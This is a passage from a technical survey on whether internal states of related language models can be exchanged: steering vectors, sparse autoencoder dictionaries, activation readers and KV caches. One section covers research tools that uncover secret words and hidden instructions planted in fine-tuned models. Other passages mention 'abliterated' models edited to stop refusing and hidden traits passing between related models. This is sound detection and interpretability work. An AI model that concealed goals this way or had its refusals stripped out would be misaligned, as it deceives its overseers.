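| Math | Base | 0.32 | 0.74 | no Math model |
| Math | Instruct | 0.31 | −0.34 | no Math model |
| Instruct | Math | 0.21 | 0.05 | no Math model |

The base model's vectors keep between about half and nearly all of their value in the Instruct child, while the Instruct model's vectors keep only about a third of theirs in the base model. Any mismatch between the two models' coordinates is the same in both directions, so something else must contribute to the low figures. The vectors for an Instruct model probably supply only what that model still lacked, and a base model lacks more.

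The Instruct and Math models are siblings, and vectors usually transfer less well between them than between parent and child. At 7 billion parameters, the Math model's vectors harmed the Instruct model. Each sibling has moved away from the base model independently, so the difference between them combines both shifts.

Part of the successful transfer may have a simple cause. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector at the last layer mostly makes the model more likely to begin its answer with the word "To". Sinii and colleagues got about 75 per cent of the same gain by adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without any vector. Transferring a preference for one opening word requires little more than an output matrix that has stayed roughly the same. The experiment also had no unrelated model for comparison. Vectors from Llama-3.1-8B wouldn't fit Qwen2.5-7B, whose hidden state has fewer dimensions.

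Unrelated models arrange behaviours in partly similar ways, even though they don't share coordinates. Gröger and colleagues trained one constant vector for each of 75 behaviours in 14 models and compared the angles between the vectors within each model. The rank order of these angles correlated at 0.64 between models from different families. Reordering a model's neurons doesn't change the angles, so two models can have similar angles even if no vector from one works in the other. This similarity is presumably why a translator between unrelated models can work.

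According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), a hidden trait passes from a teacher to a student through text unrelated to the trait only if the two models are related, because unrelated models lack common coordinates.

### Feature dictionaries on the child of the model they came from

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers train the dictionary on the states of one layer of one model and hope that each direction stands for something recognisable, such as an error in code. Training a new dictionary for every derivative would take a lot of compute, so several groups have checked whether the base model's dictionary still works on its derivatives.

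A common test replaces the model's hidden state with the dictionary's reconstruction and measures how much worse the model then predicts the next token. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) did this with a dictionary trained on the base model of Gemma-2-2B. The prediction loss rose by 0.863 on the base model and by 0.886 on its chat version, a difference of less than 3 per cent. Both increases are large, so the dictionary was imprecise even on the base model. *Gemma Scope* (2024), Google's release of such dictionaries, reports a similar test on chat responses from the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, in which the base dictionaries did almost as well as ones Google had trained on the chat model itself.

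A dictionary can miss features of a model with little effect on prediction loss. Google's researchers suspect that fine-tuning mostly changes the weight given to existing features and also adds some new chat features, which matter little for predicting the next token. If so, a base dictionary can give a low loss on the fine-tuned model while missing the new features. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a result consistent with this. Base and chat dictionaries gave similar losses on a Gemma chat model, but the chat dictionary better reconstructed the direction that governs whether the model refuses a request. Its reconstruction had a cosine of 0.98 with the true direction, compared with 0.86 for the base dictionary. The base dictionary therefore missed about 26 per cent of the direction's squared length, and the chat dictionary about 4 per cent.

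Individual features from the parent also work somewhat less well in the fine-tuned copy. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a feature from a Gemma base model that signals incorrect code scored 0.821 on a scale where 1 is perfect detection, and 0.772 in the instruction-tuned child. Steering with base features corrected 4.04 per cent of the base model's faulty programs, but 2.93 per cent of the child's. Steering is the harder test because a feature must have the right effect on the child's later layers as well as appear in its states.

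How well a base model's dictionary works on the chat model also depends on layer depth. *DLM-Scope* (2026) compared base and chat dictionaries on Dream-7B, which generates text by gradually filling in masked positions instead of writing from left to right. In the chat model, the two dictionaries behaved almost identically at every layer tested except the deepest. For the 2-billion-parameter model of the first Gemma generation, however, a base dictionary reconstructed the chat model's states poorly, according to *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026).

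That work tested linear probes, which are simple classifiers that detect one property in a hidden state. The researchers trained a probe for harmful requests on base models and applied it to reasoning models made from them by distillation. The probe still worked, although the relevant direction had rotated. A classifier only has to put a hidden state on the correct side of a dividing line, so it tolerates a rotated direction better than a reconstruction does.

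Nearly all these tests compare a base model with a chat version from the same developer, so they measure how that developer's standard post-training changes the coordinates. An outside developer's fine-tuning can be lighter or much heavier.

### Models that read a relative's hidden states

The closest thing to an actual exchange of states is a language model that answers questions about another model's internals. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made such readers by training a LoRA adapter on a copy of the model they wanted to inspect. During training they took hidden states from the original model, inserted them into the copy at placeholder tokens early in the network, and asked questions such as whether the text behind them was positive in tone. If $h_i$ is the copy's own state at a placeholder and $v_i$ the inserted one, the copy continues with

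$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \, \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

The fraction rescales the inserted state to the length of the copy's own, so only its direction counts.

The readers never saw a fine-tuned model during training. The researchers then tested them on 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B that had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The reader named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that uses a model's internals. In a version of Llama-3.3-70B that followed hidden instructions, the reader identified the instructions in 59 per cent of cases, compared with 52 per cent for the best earlier method. In both tests, the sender (the fine-tuned model) and the receiver (the reader) came from the same parent. They were not directly compatible in the strict sense, because the receiver needed training to use inserted states at all.

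In one test, a reader trained on the parent model identified what fine-tuned copies had learned better than readers trained on fine-tuned models, including those with the same secret. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) used 20 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B, each with one of five secret words. In the clearest condition, the reader trained on the parent named the word 94 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for readers trained on a sibling with a different secret and 35 per cent for readers trained on a model with the same secret. Simple probes could still find the word inside the readers that failed to name it, so the states were legible, but training had suppressed the word in the readers' answers.

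The 94 per cent is much higher than the 21 per cent for Gemma, but the conditions were easier. Bersia and Gaintseva fine-tuned these models only on the word game, whereas nine tenths of the training data for the Gemma versions was ordinary chat. They also took states from the model's replies, some of which contained hints.

A third kind of reader, a verbalizer, describes a hidden state in plain words, and a partner model then tries to rebuild the state from the description. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied verbalizers unchanged to twelve fine-tuned models, made from four base models with three secret words each. The descriptions contained the secret word at 14 to 27 per cent of positions.

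According to the first-order argument, a verbalizer should do worse the further fine-tuning has moved the states. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) plots the change in reconstruction quality against the size of the shift. In Llama the correlation is strong (−0.74), and the largest shifts lower quality by as much as 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect reconstruction. The correlation is weak in two Gemma models (−0.32 and −0.26) and practically absent in Qwen (0.05). Measuring how far the states have moved could therefore give developers a fair idea of whether the parent's tools still work on a new Llama derivative, but they would have to test the tools themselves on a Qwen derivative.

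## Passing KV caches between relatives made by different developers

A KV cache is simplest to pass between two agents that run identical weights. An agent here is one running copy of a model with its own instructions, such as a solver or a critic. In *Agent Primitives*, Jin, Kuang and colleagues (2026) built teams of agents that pass each other KV caches instead of text, with the same model for every agent in a team. Their method assumes that a receiver continues from a cache just as it would from the original text, which requires both agents to have the same parameters and the same way of encoding positions. The software must still adjust the cache for its new position. Llama and Qwen rotate each key by an angle that depends on the token's position, so if the cache comes after 200 tokens of the receiver's own instructions, its keys must be rotated by a further 200 positions. One of their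 results seems to conflict with the assumption that cache and text are equivalent. When they mixed 25 irrelevant sentences into a half-finished maths solution, a second copy of Qwen3-8B completed 77 per cent of the problems from the cache but only 40 per cent from the text. Equivalent inputs should have produced similar scores, so the text version probably presented the material to the model in a less favourable way.

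When the weights differ, the assumption is false, and whether developers should still act as if it were true depends on how much they lose by doing so. Liu's survey distinguishes two reasons they might want to. A receiver can reuse a cache to avoid work it could have done itself, or to get information it doesn't have.

### Reusing a relative's whole cache

*DroidSpeak* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) studied the first case. (Its first author is a different Liu from the survey's.) It considers a company that runs several fine-tuned versions of one model on the same long documents. Reusing a cache could save a lot of time. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct takes 4 seconds to prefill 40,000 tokens on an A100, a data-centre graphics card, but 0.08 seconds if a finished cache is available.

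The team, from the University of Chicago and Microsoft, assembled eight pairs of models from the Llama, Mistral and Phi families. The models in each pair shared a base model, which the team calls a foundation model. The sender was the receiver's parent in some pairs and its sibling in others. One sibling pair was a finance model and a chat model, both made from Llama-3-8B. For each pair, the team chose tasks on which the receiver was better than the sender, since otherwise there would be little reason to use it.

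They then gave the receiver the sender's cache for the entire prompt and let it start writing. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages, most receivers lost more than half of their F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1. Losses on the other five datasets varied. Relatives are therefore directly compatible in this test, but often with a loss of accuracy that few users would accept.

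The receivers still did better than the senders did alone, as the two-neuron example would suggest, because the weights a receiver uses while writing still work on a borrowed cache.

To find which layers caused the damage, the team borrowed the cache for one layer at a time and let the receiver compute the rest. On average, only 11 per cent of a model's layers were "critical", meaning that borrowing that layer alone cut F1 by more than 10 per cent. In a 32-layer model that is three or four layers. The critical layers differed between pairs, but for a given pair they stayed largely the same across texts. In the finance and chat pair the worst was layer 23, and borrowing it changed the score on many individual questions by more than half.

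The 11 per cent figure comes from replacing one layer at a time, so it may not hold when all the layers are replaced at once. Thirty small errors can add up to a large one.

### Recomputing one block of layers

DroidSpeak's remedy is to let the receiver compute part of the cache with its own weights and borrow the rest.

1. Before the system goes into service, its operator profiles the pair. The receiver works through 50 sample texts from HotpotQA, and the operator tries every unbroken block of layers as the part to recompute and records the F1 score for each.
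2. The operator looks for the smallest block that keeps the receiver within 5 per cent of its normal score. For one pair this was a block of 11 layers.
3. In service, the sender processes a document and stores its KV cache. It also stores the hidden states of all the document's tokens at the layer where the block begins.
4. The receiver loads those hidden states and runs its own weights over the block, which gives it its own keys and values for those layers.
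5. Meanwhile it loads the sender's keys and values for all the other layers, and then it begins to write.

Recomputing only the critical layers works badly when they are scattered, even though it seems to require less computation. In one pair of models, the critical layers were 16 to 18, 20, and 25 to 27. To recompute layer 20, the receiver needs the hidden state of every document token as it enters that layer. It doesn't have these because it used the sender's cache at layer 19 and so computed nothing for the document's tokens there. It has to load the sender's hidden states again at layer 20, and once more at layer 25.

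Each restart adds loading time and reduces accuracy. In these Llama models, a layer's hidden states are two to four times as large as its keys and values, so they take longer to load. The sender's hidden states are also slightly wrong for the receiver. With restarts at layers 16, 20 and 25, the receiver takes in that error three times, and each time it discards what its own weights had just computed for the document. If it recomputes every layer from 16 to 27, it computes twelve layers instead of seven but takes in the error only once. Liu and colleagues measured a much lower output error with the unbroken block.

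With the right block for each pair, prefill was 1.7 to 3.1 times faster than computing the whole cache (2.1 times on average), with little or no loss of quality. Under heavy load, the servers could handle two to four times as many requests. In a test with two cooperating agents, one writing Python functions and the other testing them, the wait for the first token was 2.7 times shorter, and the share of programming problems solved did not fall.

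A factor of 2.1 leaves about half of the prefill time, and it is far smaller than the factor of 50 between 4 seconds and 0.08 seconds. The two factors come from different set-ups, and the 2.1 includes the time taken to send data between machines, but most of the difference arises because the models have different weights.

The team also compared their method with CacheBlend, an earlier technique that recomputes selected tokens instead of selected layers. At a similar speed, DroidSpeak's quality was 5 to 33 per cent higher. This suggests that the mismatch between relatives is concentrated more in particular layers than in particular tokens. The comparison is a little unfair to CacheBlend, though, because it selects tokens using only the first layer, where relatives have had the least chance to diverge.

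Profiling time matters most for anyone who hopes to use a model family as a common format. A 32-layer model has 528 possible blocks, and testing them all for Llama-3-8B takes three hours on one A100. Treating layers two at a time makes this about three times faster. Profiles also carry over fairly well between datasets, with scores differing by 2 points on average and 4 at most. But each profile is valid only for one sender and one receiver. Ten derivatives of the same base model form 90 sender-receiver pairs, which would take 270 hours to profile in full or about 90 hours with the shortcut. A company can do that for its own ten models, but developers who have had no contact can't rely on this approach because nobody has profiled their pair.

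### Answering from a cache without the text

In DroidSpeak's setting, the receiver could have read the document itself. *KVComm* (Shi, Chiesa and colleagues, 2025) studies the case where the receiver never sees it. The sender reads a long passage, called the context, and the receiver gets only a question about it, so it can learn about the passage only through the cache.

The group, at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, doesn't recompute or translate anything. In each selected layer $l$, the software puts the sender's keys and values in front of the receiver's own:

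$$k_r^l \leftarrow [\,k_s^l \,;\, k_r^l\,], \qquad v_r^l \leftarrow [\,v_s^l \,;\, v_r^l\,]$$

The subscripts $s$ and $r$ stand for sender and receiver, and the semicolon means that one list follows the other. When the receiver processes a token of the question, it compares that token's query with the keys of both the passage and the question, as if it had read both. If the passage has 1,000 tokens, the software numbers the question's tokens from 1,001 onwards in every layer, including those where it adds nothing from the sender, so that positions agree throughout the model.

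The sender doesn't need to send all its layers. To choose them, Shi and colleagues first measure how much attention the question pays to the passage in each layer:

$$u_l = \frac{1}{H\, n} \sum_{h,\,q,\,c} a^l_{h,q,c}$$

Here $a^l_{h,q,c}$ is the share of attention that question token $q$ gives to passage token $c$ in head $h$ of layer $l$. The formula adds up these shares over all the passage's tokens and averages them over the $H$ heads and the question's $n$ tokens. The researchers rescale $u_l$ to a score $S_a^l$, which is 0 for the layer with the least attention and 1 for the layer with the most, and combine it with a preference for layers near the middle of the model:

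$$S^l = \alpha\, S_a^l + (1-\alpha)\, \exp\!\left(-\frac{(l-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The centre $\mu$ is half the number of layers, and the width $\sigma$ is 10. The receiver gets the KV caches of the layers with the highest $S^l$. One example question is enough to choose the layers for a pair of models and a dataset, which takes far less computation than DroidSpeak's profiling.

The preference for middle layers has less influence than one would expect from the formula. For Llama models the researchers set $\alpha$ to 1, which removes the preference. For Qwen and Falcon models $\alpha$ is 0.8, so in the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B the preference lowers the last layer's score by about 0.13 points relative to the middle layer's, while attention alone can change a score by 0.8.

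### Five pairs from different uploaders

Four of the nine pairs were two copies of one model. The other five come closest in this literature to a test between independent developers, since sender and receiver came from different Hugging Face accounts. The table gives the F1 scores on HotpotQA. "Text debate" means the two models exchanged written messages over two rounds, with the sender summarising the passage.

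| Sender (uploader) | Receiver (uploader) | Question only | Text debate | Cache, 70% of layers | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct-abliterated (huihui-ai) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-3B (suayptalha) | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| EvolCodeLlama-3.1-8B-Instruct (yuvraj17) | ToolACE-2-Llama-3.1-8B (Team-ACE) | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-SuperNova-Lite (arcee-ai) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (deepseek-ai) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
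| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-Uncensored (Orion-zhen) | Bespoke-Stratos-7B (bespokelabs) | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| falcon3-ultraset (ehristoforu) | Falcon3-7B-Instruct-abliterated (huihui-ai) | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.76 |

In the first pair, the receiver scored 0.23 without help, 0.65 with 70 per cent of the sender's layers, and 0.73 when it read the passage itself. On the full set of 7,405 questions, it scored 0.71 with those layers and 0.77 when it read the passage. No one had trained either model to work with the other.

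The uploader of an "abliterated" model has edited its weights so that it stops refusing requests. That is a light change, so the first and last pairs in the table are nearly parent and child. The Arcee and DeepSeek pair did just as well, which is more telling because two companies trained those models separately and for different purposes.

The distance from 0.65 to 0.73 looks like the cost of different weights, but most of it isn't. Two copies of one model also lose something when only 70 per cent of the layers go across. A fairer measure is the share of the possible gain that the cache delivers,

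$$\frac{\text{cache} - \text{question only}}{\text{full text} - \text{question only}}$$

which for the first pair is 0.42 / 0.50, or 84 per cent. The next table compares this share for the relatives with the share for two copies of the Instruct model that they descend from.

| Family | Relatives from different uploaders | Two copies of the parent |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 84% | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88% and 142% | 91% |
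| Falcon3-7B | 62% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70% | 108% |

Outside the Qwen family, independent fine-tuning lowers this measure by only a few points. These are single results on 500 questions, and a receiver's own weaknesses affect both the numerator and the denominator, so differences of 4 or 7 points mean little. The Qwen gap is much larger and probably real.

Two of the shares exceed 100 per cent because the receiver did better with the cache than with the passage. ToolACE, a model trained to call software tools, scored 0.51 with the cache and 0.37 with the text. Shi and colleagues suggest that the sender may understand the passage better than the receiver, and that leaving out some layers may keep the receiver from attending to distractions. The second explanation can't depend on the two models having different weights, since the two Qwen copies show the effect too.

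### The weaker Qwen pair

Text debate raised the Qwen receiver's score only from 0.13 to 0.16. Sending the cache raised it to 0.41 with 70 per cent of the layers and 0.28 with half of them. With 30 per cent, the score fell to 0.02, which is worse than sending nothing.

Different weights are not the only cause of the failure, since two identical copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also failed with 30 per cent of the layers, scoring 0.06 against 0.19 with the question alone. The choice of layers also matters more in this family. When the researchers picked 70 per cent of the layers at random, the Qwen relatives fell from 0.41 to 0.14 and the identical copies from 0.72 to 0.28, whereas the Llama-3.2-3B relatives only fell from 0.65 to 0.62. Qwen2.5 seems to need particular layers of the cache, whichever model produced it, and different weights reduce the score further.

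This also affects how much the method reduces traffic. The group reports up to three times less traffic than sending the full cache, which corresponds to the 30 per cent setting. At 70 per cent, the setting that works on HotpotQA, traffic falls by a factor of 1.4. The saving in computation is larger, with the method taking 2.5 to 6 times less work than putting the passage and the question through the receiver together.

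In the comparison with text, the sender wrote its messages without knowing the question, so it had to guess what to include. Raising its limit from 128 to 1,024 tokens helped very little. Passing a cache avoids this problem because the cache carries the whole passage, but forwarding the passage itself avoids it too. The cache beats the sender's summaries by a wide margin. Compared with forwarding the passage, it takes less computation but usually gives somewhat worse answers.

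### Why the hidden state fails where the cache works

The same experiments include a simpler method from Ramesh and Li, which passes on only the hidden state of the passage's last token and substitutes it for the receiver's last-token state. This scored 0.05 in the first Llama pair, compared with 0.23 for the question alone, and 0.00 in the Qwen pair. By the later layers, the last token's hidden state holds most of what the receiver has computed about the question, and the replacement erases it. Adding or averaging the two states did less harm but barely helped.

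At least for Llama, the loss probably comes from the foreign state being a worse fit as well as from overwriting. Two identical copies of Llama-3.2-3B lost only 0.03 from the replacement (0.16 to 0.13), whereas the relatives lost 0.18. A cache partly avoids both problems because it leaves the receiver's own states in place, and the receiver's attention can give a foreign entry little weight if its key doesn't match.

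This may also explain why DroidSpeak found heavy losses on HotpotQA and KVComm found light ones. In DroidSpeak's whole-cache test, the receiver reused the sender's cache for the entire prompt and ran only its own new tokens through its weights. In KVComm, the receiver processes the question itself, in all layers, and uses the sender's cache only for the passage, so its own training has more influence on the answer. The two papers also used different models and versions of the dataset, so this is only a likely explanation.

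The two methods also differ on scattered layers, which DroidSpeak avoids and KVComm prefers, because they handle gaps differently. Scattered layers hurt in DroidSpeak because the receiver has to restart its computation from the other model's hidden states at every gap. In KVComm, the receiver never restarts. It attends to the passage in some layers and not in others, so a gap loses only the information in the missing layers.

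A receiver can also use caches from two relatives at once. In a small trial, Shi and colleagues joined the caches of two senders from different uploaders and gave them to a receiver from a third. Two senders did better than one in 17 of 27 cases. With 70 per cent of the layers, adding a second Qwen sender raised the HotpotQA score from 0.41 to 0.50. In the Falcon family, a second sender often made results worse.

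### Splitting a cache into a base part and an adapter part

If the relatives are adapters on one frozen base model, the formula for a key shows exactly which part of the cache they have in common. With $B_i A_i$ as the product that adapter $i$ adds to the base model's key matrix $W_K$, a token's key is

$$k_i = (W_K + B_i A_i)\, h_i = \underbrace{W_K h_i}_{\text{base part}} + \underbrace{B_i A_i h_i}_{\text{adapter part}}$$

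and its value splits in the same way. LRAgent, a method from 2026 that Liu lists among those that transmit KV caches, makes use of this split.

Sharing the base part of the cache saves memory because the adapter part is small. In Llama-3-8B, a token's key has 1,024 numbers per layer. With a rank-16 adapter, the software can store $A_i h_i$, which has only 16, and multiply by $B_i$ when it needs the full adapter part. For the keys, ten adapters with separate full caches would store 10,240 numbers per token and layer, while one shared base part and ten small adapter parts take 1,184.

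However, the base part is identical across adapters only in the first layer. The matrix $W_K$ is the same for all adapters, but the incoming hidden state $h_i$ differs once the adapters have acted. Using one base part for all of them in later layers therefore introduces the same kind of error as in DroidSpeak. The error should be smaller than when the receiver reuses the whole cache, since the adapter part is correct for the model that uses it.

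A receiver that has never processed the document also needs $A_i h_i$ for its own adapter, and computing that requires the hidden states, which it would normally get by doing the prefill. It can skip the prefill if all adapters have the same $A$ and differ only in $B$, because the sender's 16 numbers then work for every adapter. One operator can arrange this when training its own adapters. Developers who train adapters independently will end up with different $A$ matrices, so for them the split mainly saves memory when somebody runs many adapters on one server.

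The split still works if a developer has merged the adapter into the weights, because anyone with the base model can subtract its weights from the merged ones and recover the product $BA$. It is of little use for ordinary fine-tuning, because that changes the whole matrix and the change usually can't be stored as a small pair of matrices.

### Whether receivers use the content

A better score with a cache doesn't prove that the receiver used the information in it. The extra entries might, for instance, push the receiver towards a more suitable style of answer regardless of what they contain. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) tested this in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* by replacing the cache with others of the same shape and changing nothing else. The replacements included the cache from a different question, a cache full of zeros, and random numbers with the same average and spread as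 the real ones.

The researchers began with a task that the receiver can't solve alone. The sender sees four lines, each pairing a made-up name with a made-up word. The receiver sees only one of the words and has to say which name it belongs to. They ran this first on LatentMAS, which passes the complete cache between copies of one model, and later on their own adaptation of KVComm. The table gives the average number of correct answers out of 500 with Qwen3-8B. Random guessing would average 125.

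| What the receiver gets | LatentMAS, all layers | KVComm, 11 of 36 layers |
|---|---|---|
| The right cache | 500 | 158 |
| The same facts as text | 500 | 499 |
| A cache with irrelevant facts | 122 | 119 |
| The cache from another question | 55 | 113 |
| A cache of zeros | 9 | 121 |

The receiver clearly uses the content of a complete cache, even when that content is wrong. Given another question's cache, it chose the answer that fitted the other question 64 per cent of the time, which is why it scored below chance. The pattern was the same for Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-14B and Microsoft's phi-4, and a little weaker for Mistral-Nemo-12B, which got about 85 per cent right.

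KVComm's cache also conveyed some information, but much less. The right cache beat one from another question by 9 percentage points, compared with 89 for LatentMAS. The test was harsh on KVComm because Cheng and colleagues used its 30 per cent setting, which had already failed between identical copies of Qwen2.5. KVComm might well have done much better at 70 per cent.

On ordinary benchmarks the effect of the content disappeared, because a receiver that is given the problem and can solve it alone doesn't need the sender. With Qwen3-8B, the receiver solved 93.68 per cent of a set of school maths problems whether it got the right cache or one from another problem. Across seven combinations of Qwen3 model and benchmark, the researchers could bound the difference within 2.8 points either way, which is the average gain claimed for LatentMAS.

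On medical exam questions, the right cache beat a cache of zeros by 14.7 points but beat the cache from another question by only 0.4. Nearly all the benefit therefore came from having some normal cache in place, and the comparison with zeros alone would have been misleading evidence of communication. Zhang and Emu (2026) independently audited LatentMAS with a similar swap and, according to Cheng and colleagues, also concluded that overall accuracy doesn't show what the message contributes.

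These audits are reassuring but indirect evidence about the five pairs from different uploaders. The receivers in those pairs had no access to the passage, as in the made-up-name task, and a cache from some other passage is very unlikely to have supplied the answers to HotpotQA questions. A jump from 0.23 to 0.65 is very hard to explain unless the receiver read the content. KVComm's maths dataset, on which the receiver scored 0.34 alone and 0.35 with the cache, fits the benchmark result. But the audits swapped caches only between copies of one model, or through a trained translator between a Qwen2.5 and a Qwen3 model, and the translator conveyed nothing detectable. Adding a swap between two independently fine-tuned relatives to KVComm's experiments would take little extra work.

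Identical weights don't guarantee that a cache transfer will work, either. LatentMAS didn't work at all on Llama-3.2-3B in either of its supplied configurations, although KVComm passed caches between two copies of the same model without trouble. The fault must therefore lie in how the software joins the caches. Two organisations with the same weights could still be unable to use each other's caches if their software handled such details differently.

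### Ancestry or architecture

Liu and colleagues write that DroidSpeak works across different models "so long as the LLMs have the same architecture", but all of their pairs also shared a foundation model. For models from different foundations, they name the different cache sizes as the obstacle. Shi and colleagues likewise used only identical models or derivatives of one model, and they attribute the barrier between families to differences in the structure of keys and values. If cache shape is the deciding factor, two unrelated models with the same layout should be able to exchange caches.

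By the earlier argument about neuron order, however, caches from a separately trained model with the same architecture would be useless despite having the right shape. If so, relatives succeed in these experiments because they share an ancestor, and a shared architecture is necessary but not enough.

None of these experiments can separate the effect of shared ancestry from that of shared architecture, because none includes a pair of models with the same architecture and no common ancestor. The random caches in the audit come closest. On the school maths problems, Qwen3-8B got over 92 per cent right with a cache of zeros, but at most 2 answers in 500 with a cache of random numbers that had the right shape, average and spread. So the receiver can ignore a cache of zeros but not a random one, and the right shape alone isn't enough. But another model's cache isn't random noise, and unrelated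 models do arrange some behaviours in partly similar ways, so this result may not apply to caches from unrelated models.

A proper control would pretrain a model twice from different random weights, with the same layout and tokenizer, then fine-tune one of the two. The fine-tuned model would receive caches of the same passages from the model it was tuned from and from the separately pretrained one. If only the first model's caches worked, compatibility would depend on shared pretrained weights. If both worked equally well, developers would only need to agree on a layout, not start from the same weights.

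## Where compatibility stops: sizes, versions and heavier retraining

A family name is a poor guide to whether two models can exchange internal states, as the eight pairs in the table show. Exchange is "defined" if every key and value of one model has an obvious place in the other's cache, so that software can insert them without further choices. The receiving model may still be unable to use them.

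| Pair | Common ancestor | Same cache shape | Direct cache exchange defined |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Yes, Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-8B | Yes, Qwen3-8B-Base | Yes | Yes |
| Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B | Yes, Meta pruned the larger model | No, 28 and 32 layers | No |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B | No | No, 2 and 4 key-value heads per layer | No |
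| Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B | None known | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 | No, separate pretraining | Yes | Yes |
| Pythia-160M, two random seeds | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M | No | No, 12 and 24 layers | No |

Compatibility among Llama models doesn't follow brand. DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter model is compatible with Meta's because DeepSeek started from Meta's weights and kept their layout. Meta's own Llama-3.2-3B isn't compatible with Llama-3.1-8B, although Meta made it from that model by pruning, which means removing parts of a network and then training what is left.

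The two Pythia seeds are the reverse case. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, trained Pythia-160M several times from different random starting weights. The resulting models have the same dimensions and tokenizer, but they shouldn't be able to use each other's caches if neuron order matters as much as argued earlier.

### The same layout from another pretraining run

The experiments on relatives couldn't separate the effect of ancestry from that of architecture. *KVShareArena* (Shi, Zheng and Lou, 2026) comes closer by keeping the receiver, questions and documents the same and changing only which model wrote the cache. (This Shi is not the first author of KVComm.) The software cached each document separately, joined the caches for each question and corrected the positions.

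In six pairs, the two models had the same base model or one was the other's base. Changing the writer in these pairs lowered F1 by 0.008 on average and by 0.035 at worst, over 18 tests. One of the receivers, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, also read caches from Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct, which has the same architecture but, according to the team, comes from a different pretraining run. F1 fell by 0.165, 0.183 and 0.214 on the three datasets. Having the documents raised this receiver's F1 by only 0.30 to 0.36, so the foreign caches removed a large part of that gain. The repair methods did no better as a group, and one of them lowered F1 by 0.32.

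This is good evidence that a shared layout isn't enough, but it comes from one pair of models and 100 questions per dataset. The Coder model also specialises in programming, so its training data may account for some of the loss. The two Pythia seeds would be a cleaner test.

### Width, layers, tokenizers and positions

Caches have compatible shapes across more pairs of models than hidden states do. A cache's shape depends on the number of layers, the number of key-value heads and the key length, but not on the width of the hidden state. Qwen3-8B has hidden states of 4,096 numbers and Qwen3-4B has hidden states of 2,560, but both have 36 layers, 8 key-value heads per layer and a key length of 128. KVComm's method can run on this pair because it sends only keys and values, but DroidSpeak's cannot because the receiver also has to load some of the sender's hidden states.

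When two models have different numbers of layers, it isn't obvious which layers correspond. Layer 14 of a 28-layer model might correspond to layer 14 or layer 16 of a 32-layer model, or to neither, so someone has to choose or train a mapping.

When two models use different tokenizers, software that combines their caches position by position can pair entries that don't match. If one model cuts "strawberry" into "straw" and "berry" and the other into "str", "aw" and "berry", the second entry stands for "berry" in one cache and "aw" in the other. KVComm avoids this because its way of joining caches doesn't require the entries to line up. *XBridge* (2026) addresses the problem with a method for models with different vocabularies, and notes that earlier methods require the same architecture, a shared tokenizer or the same text in front of both models. Fine-tuned copies rarely have this mismatch,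 because developers normally keep the parent's tokenizer and at most add a few special tokens.

Position encoding can break an exchange even if all the shapes match. Llama and Qwen divide a key of length $d$ into pairs of numbers and rotate pair $i$ at position $t$ by the angle

$$t \cdot b^{-2i/d}$$

where $b$ is a constant that the developer chooses. Suppose an update raises $b$ from 1 million to 10 million. For the pair halfway along the key, the angle at position 10 changes by less than half a degree. At position 32,000 it changes from 32 radians to about 10, and the two versions of the key then point in nearly opposite directions. Short prompts would work and long ones would fail. The remedy needs no training, because software that knows both constants can undo the sender's rotation and apply the receiver's.

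A new generation of a family can change what a cache contains. *Positions Are Not Facts* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which studies how to update facts stored in a cache, describes Qwen3.8-27B as using ordinary attention in only some of its layers. The others use Gated DeltaNet, which keeps a running state of fixed size instead of a key and a value for every token. An older Qwen model's cache contains nothing that could fill this state. Even without this change, a new generation normally means new pretraining, so a translator would still be necessary.

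### How much retraining a pair tolerates

Nobody has yet found a threshold, such as a number of training steps, beyond which caches stop working. The measurements cover only the model pairs that developers happened to release. The simplest comparison is again from Shi, Zheng and Lou, who gave Qwen3-8B whole-prompt caches from two related models.

| Cache written by | F1 on HotpotQA | F1 on Qasper (scientific papers) |
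|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B itself | 0.559 | 0.417 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 0.527 | 0.410 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.484 | 0.353 |

Qwen3-8B lost less performance with the cache from DeepSeek's model than with the one from its own parent, the base model. This is the opposite of what we would expect from the family tree, where the parent is one step from Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek's model, a sibling, is two. Alibaba and DeepSeek both trained the base model to follow instructions and reason at length, which may have moved the internal states in a similar direction. If so, the kind of retraining matters as well as the amount.

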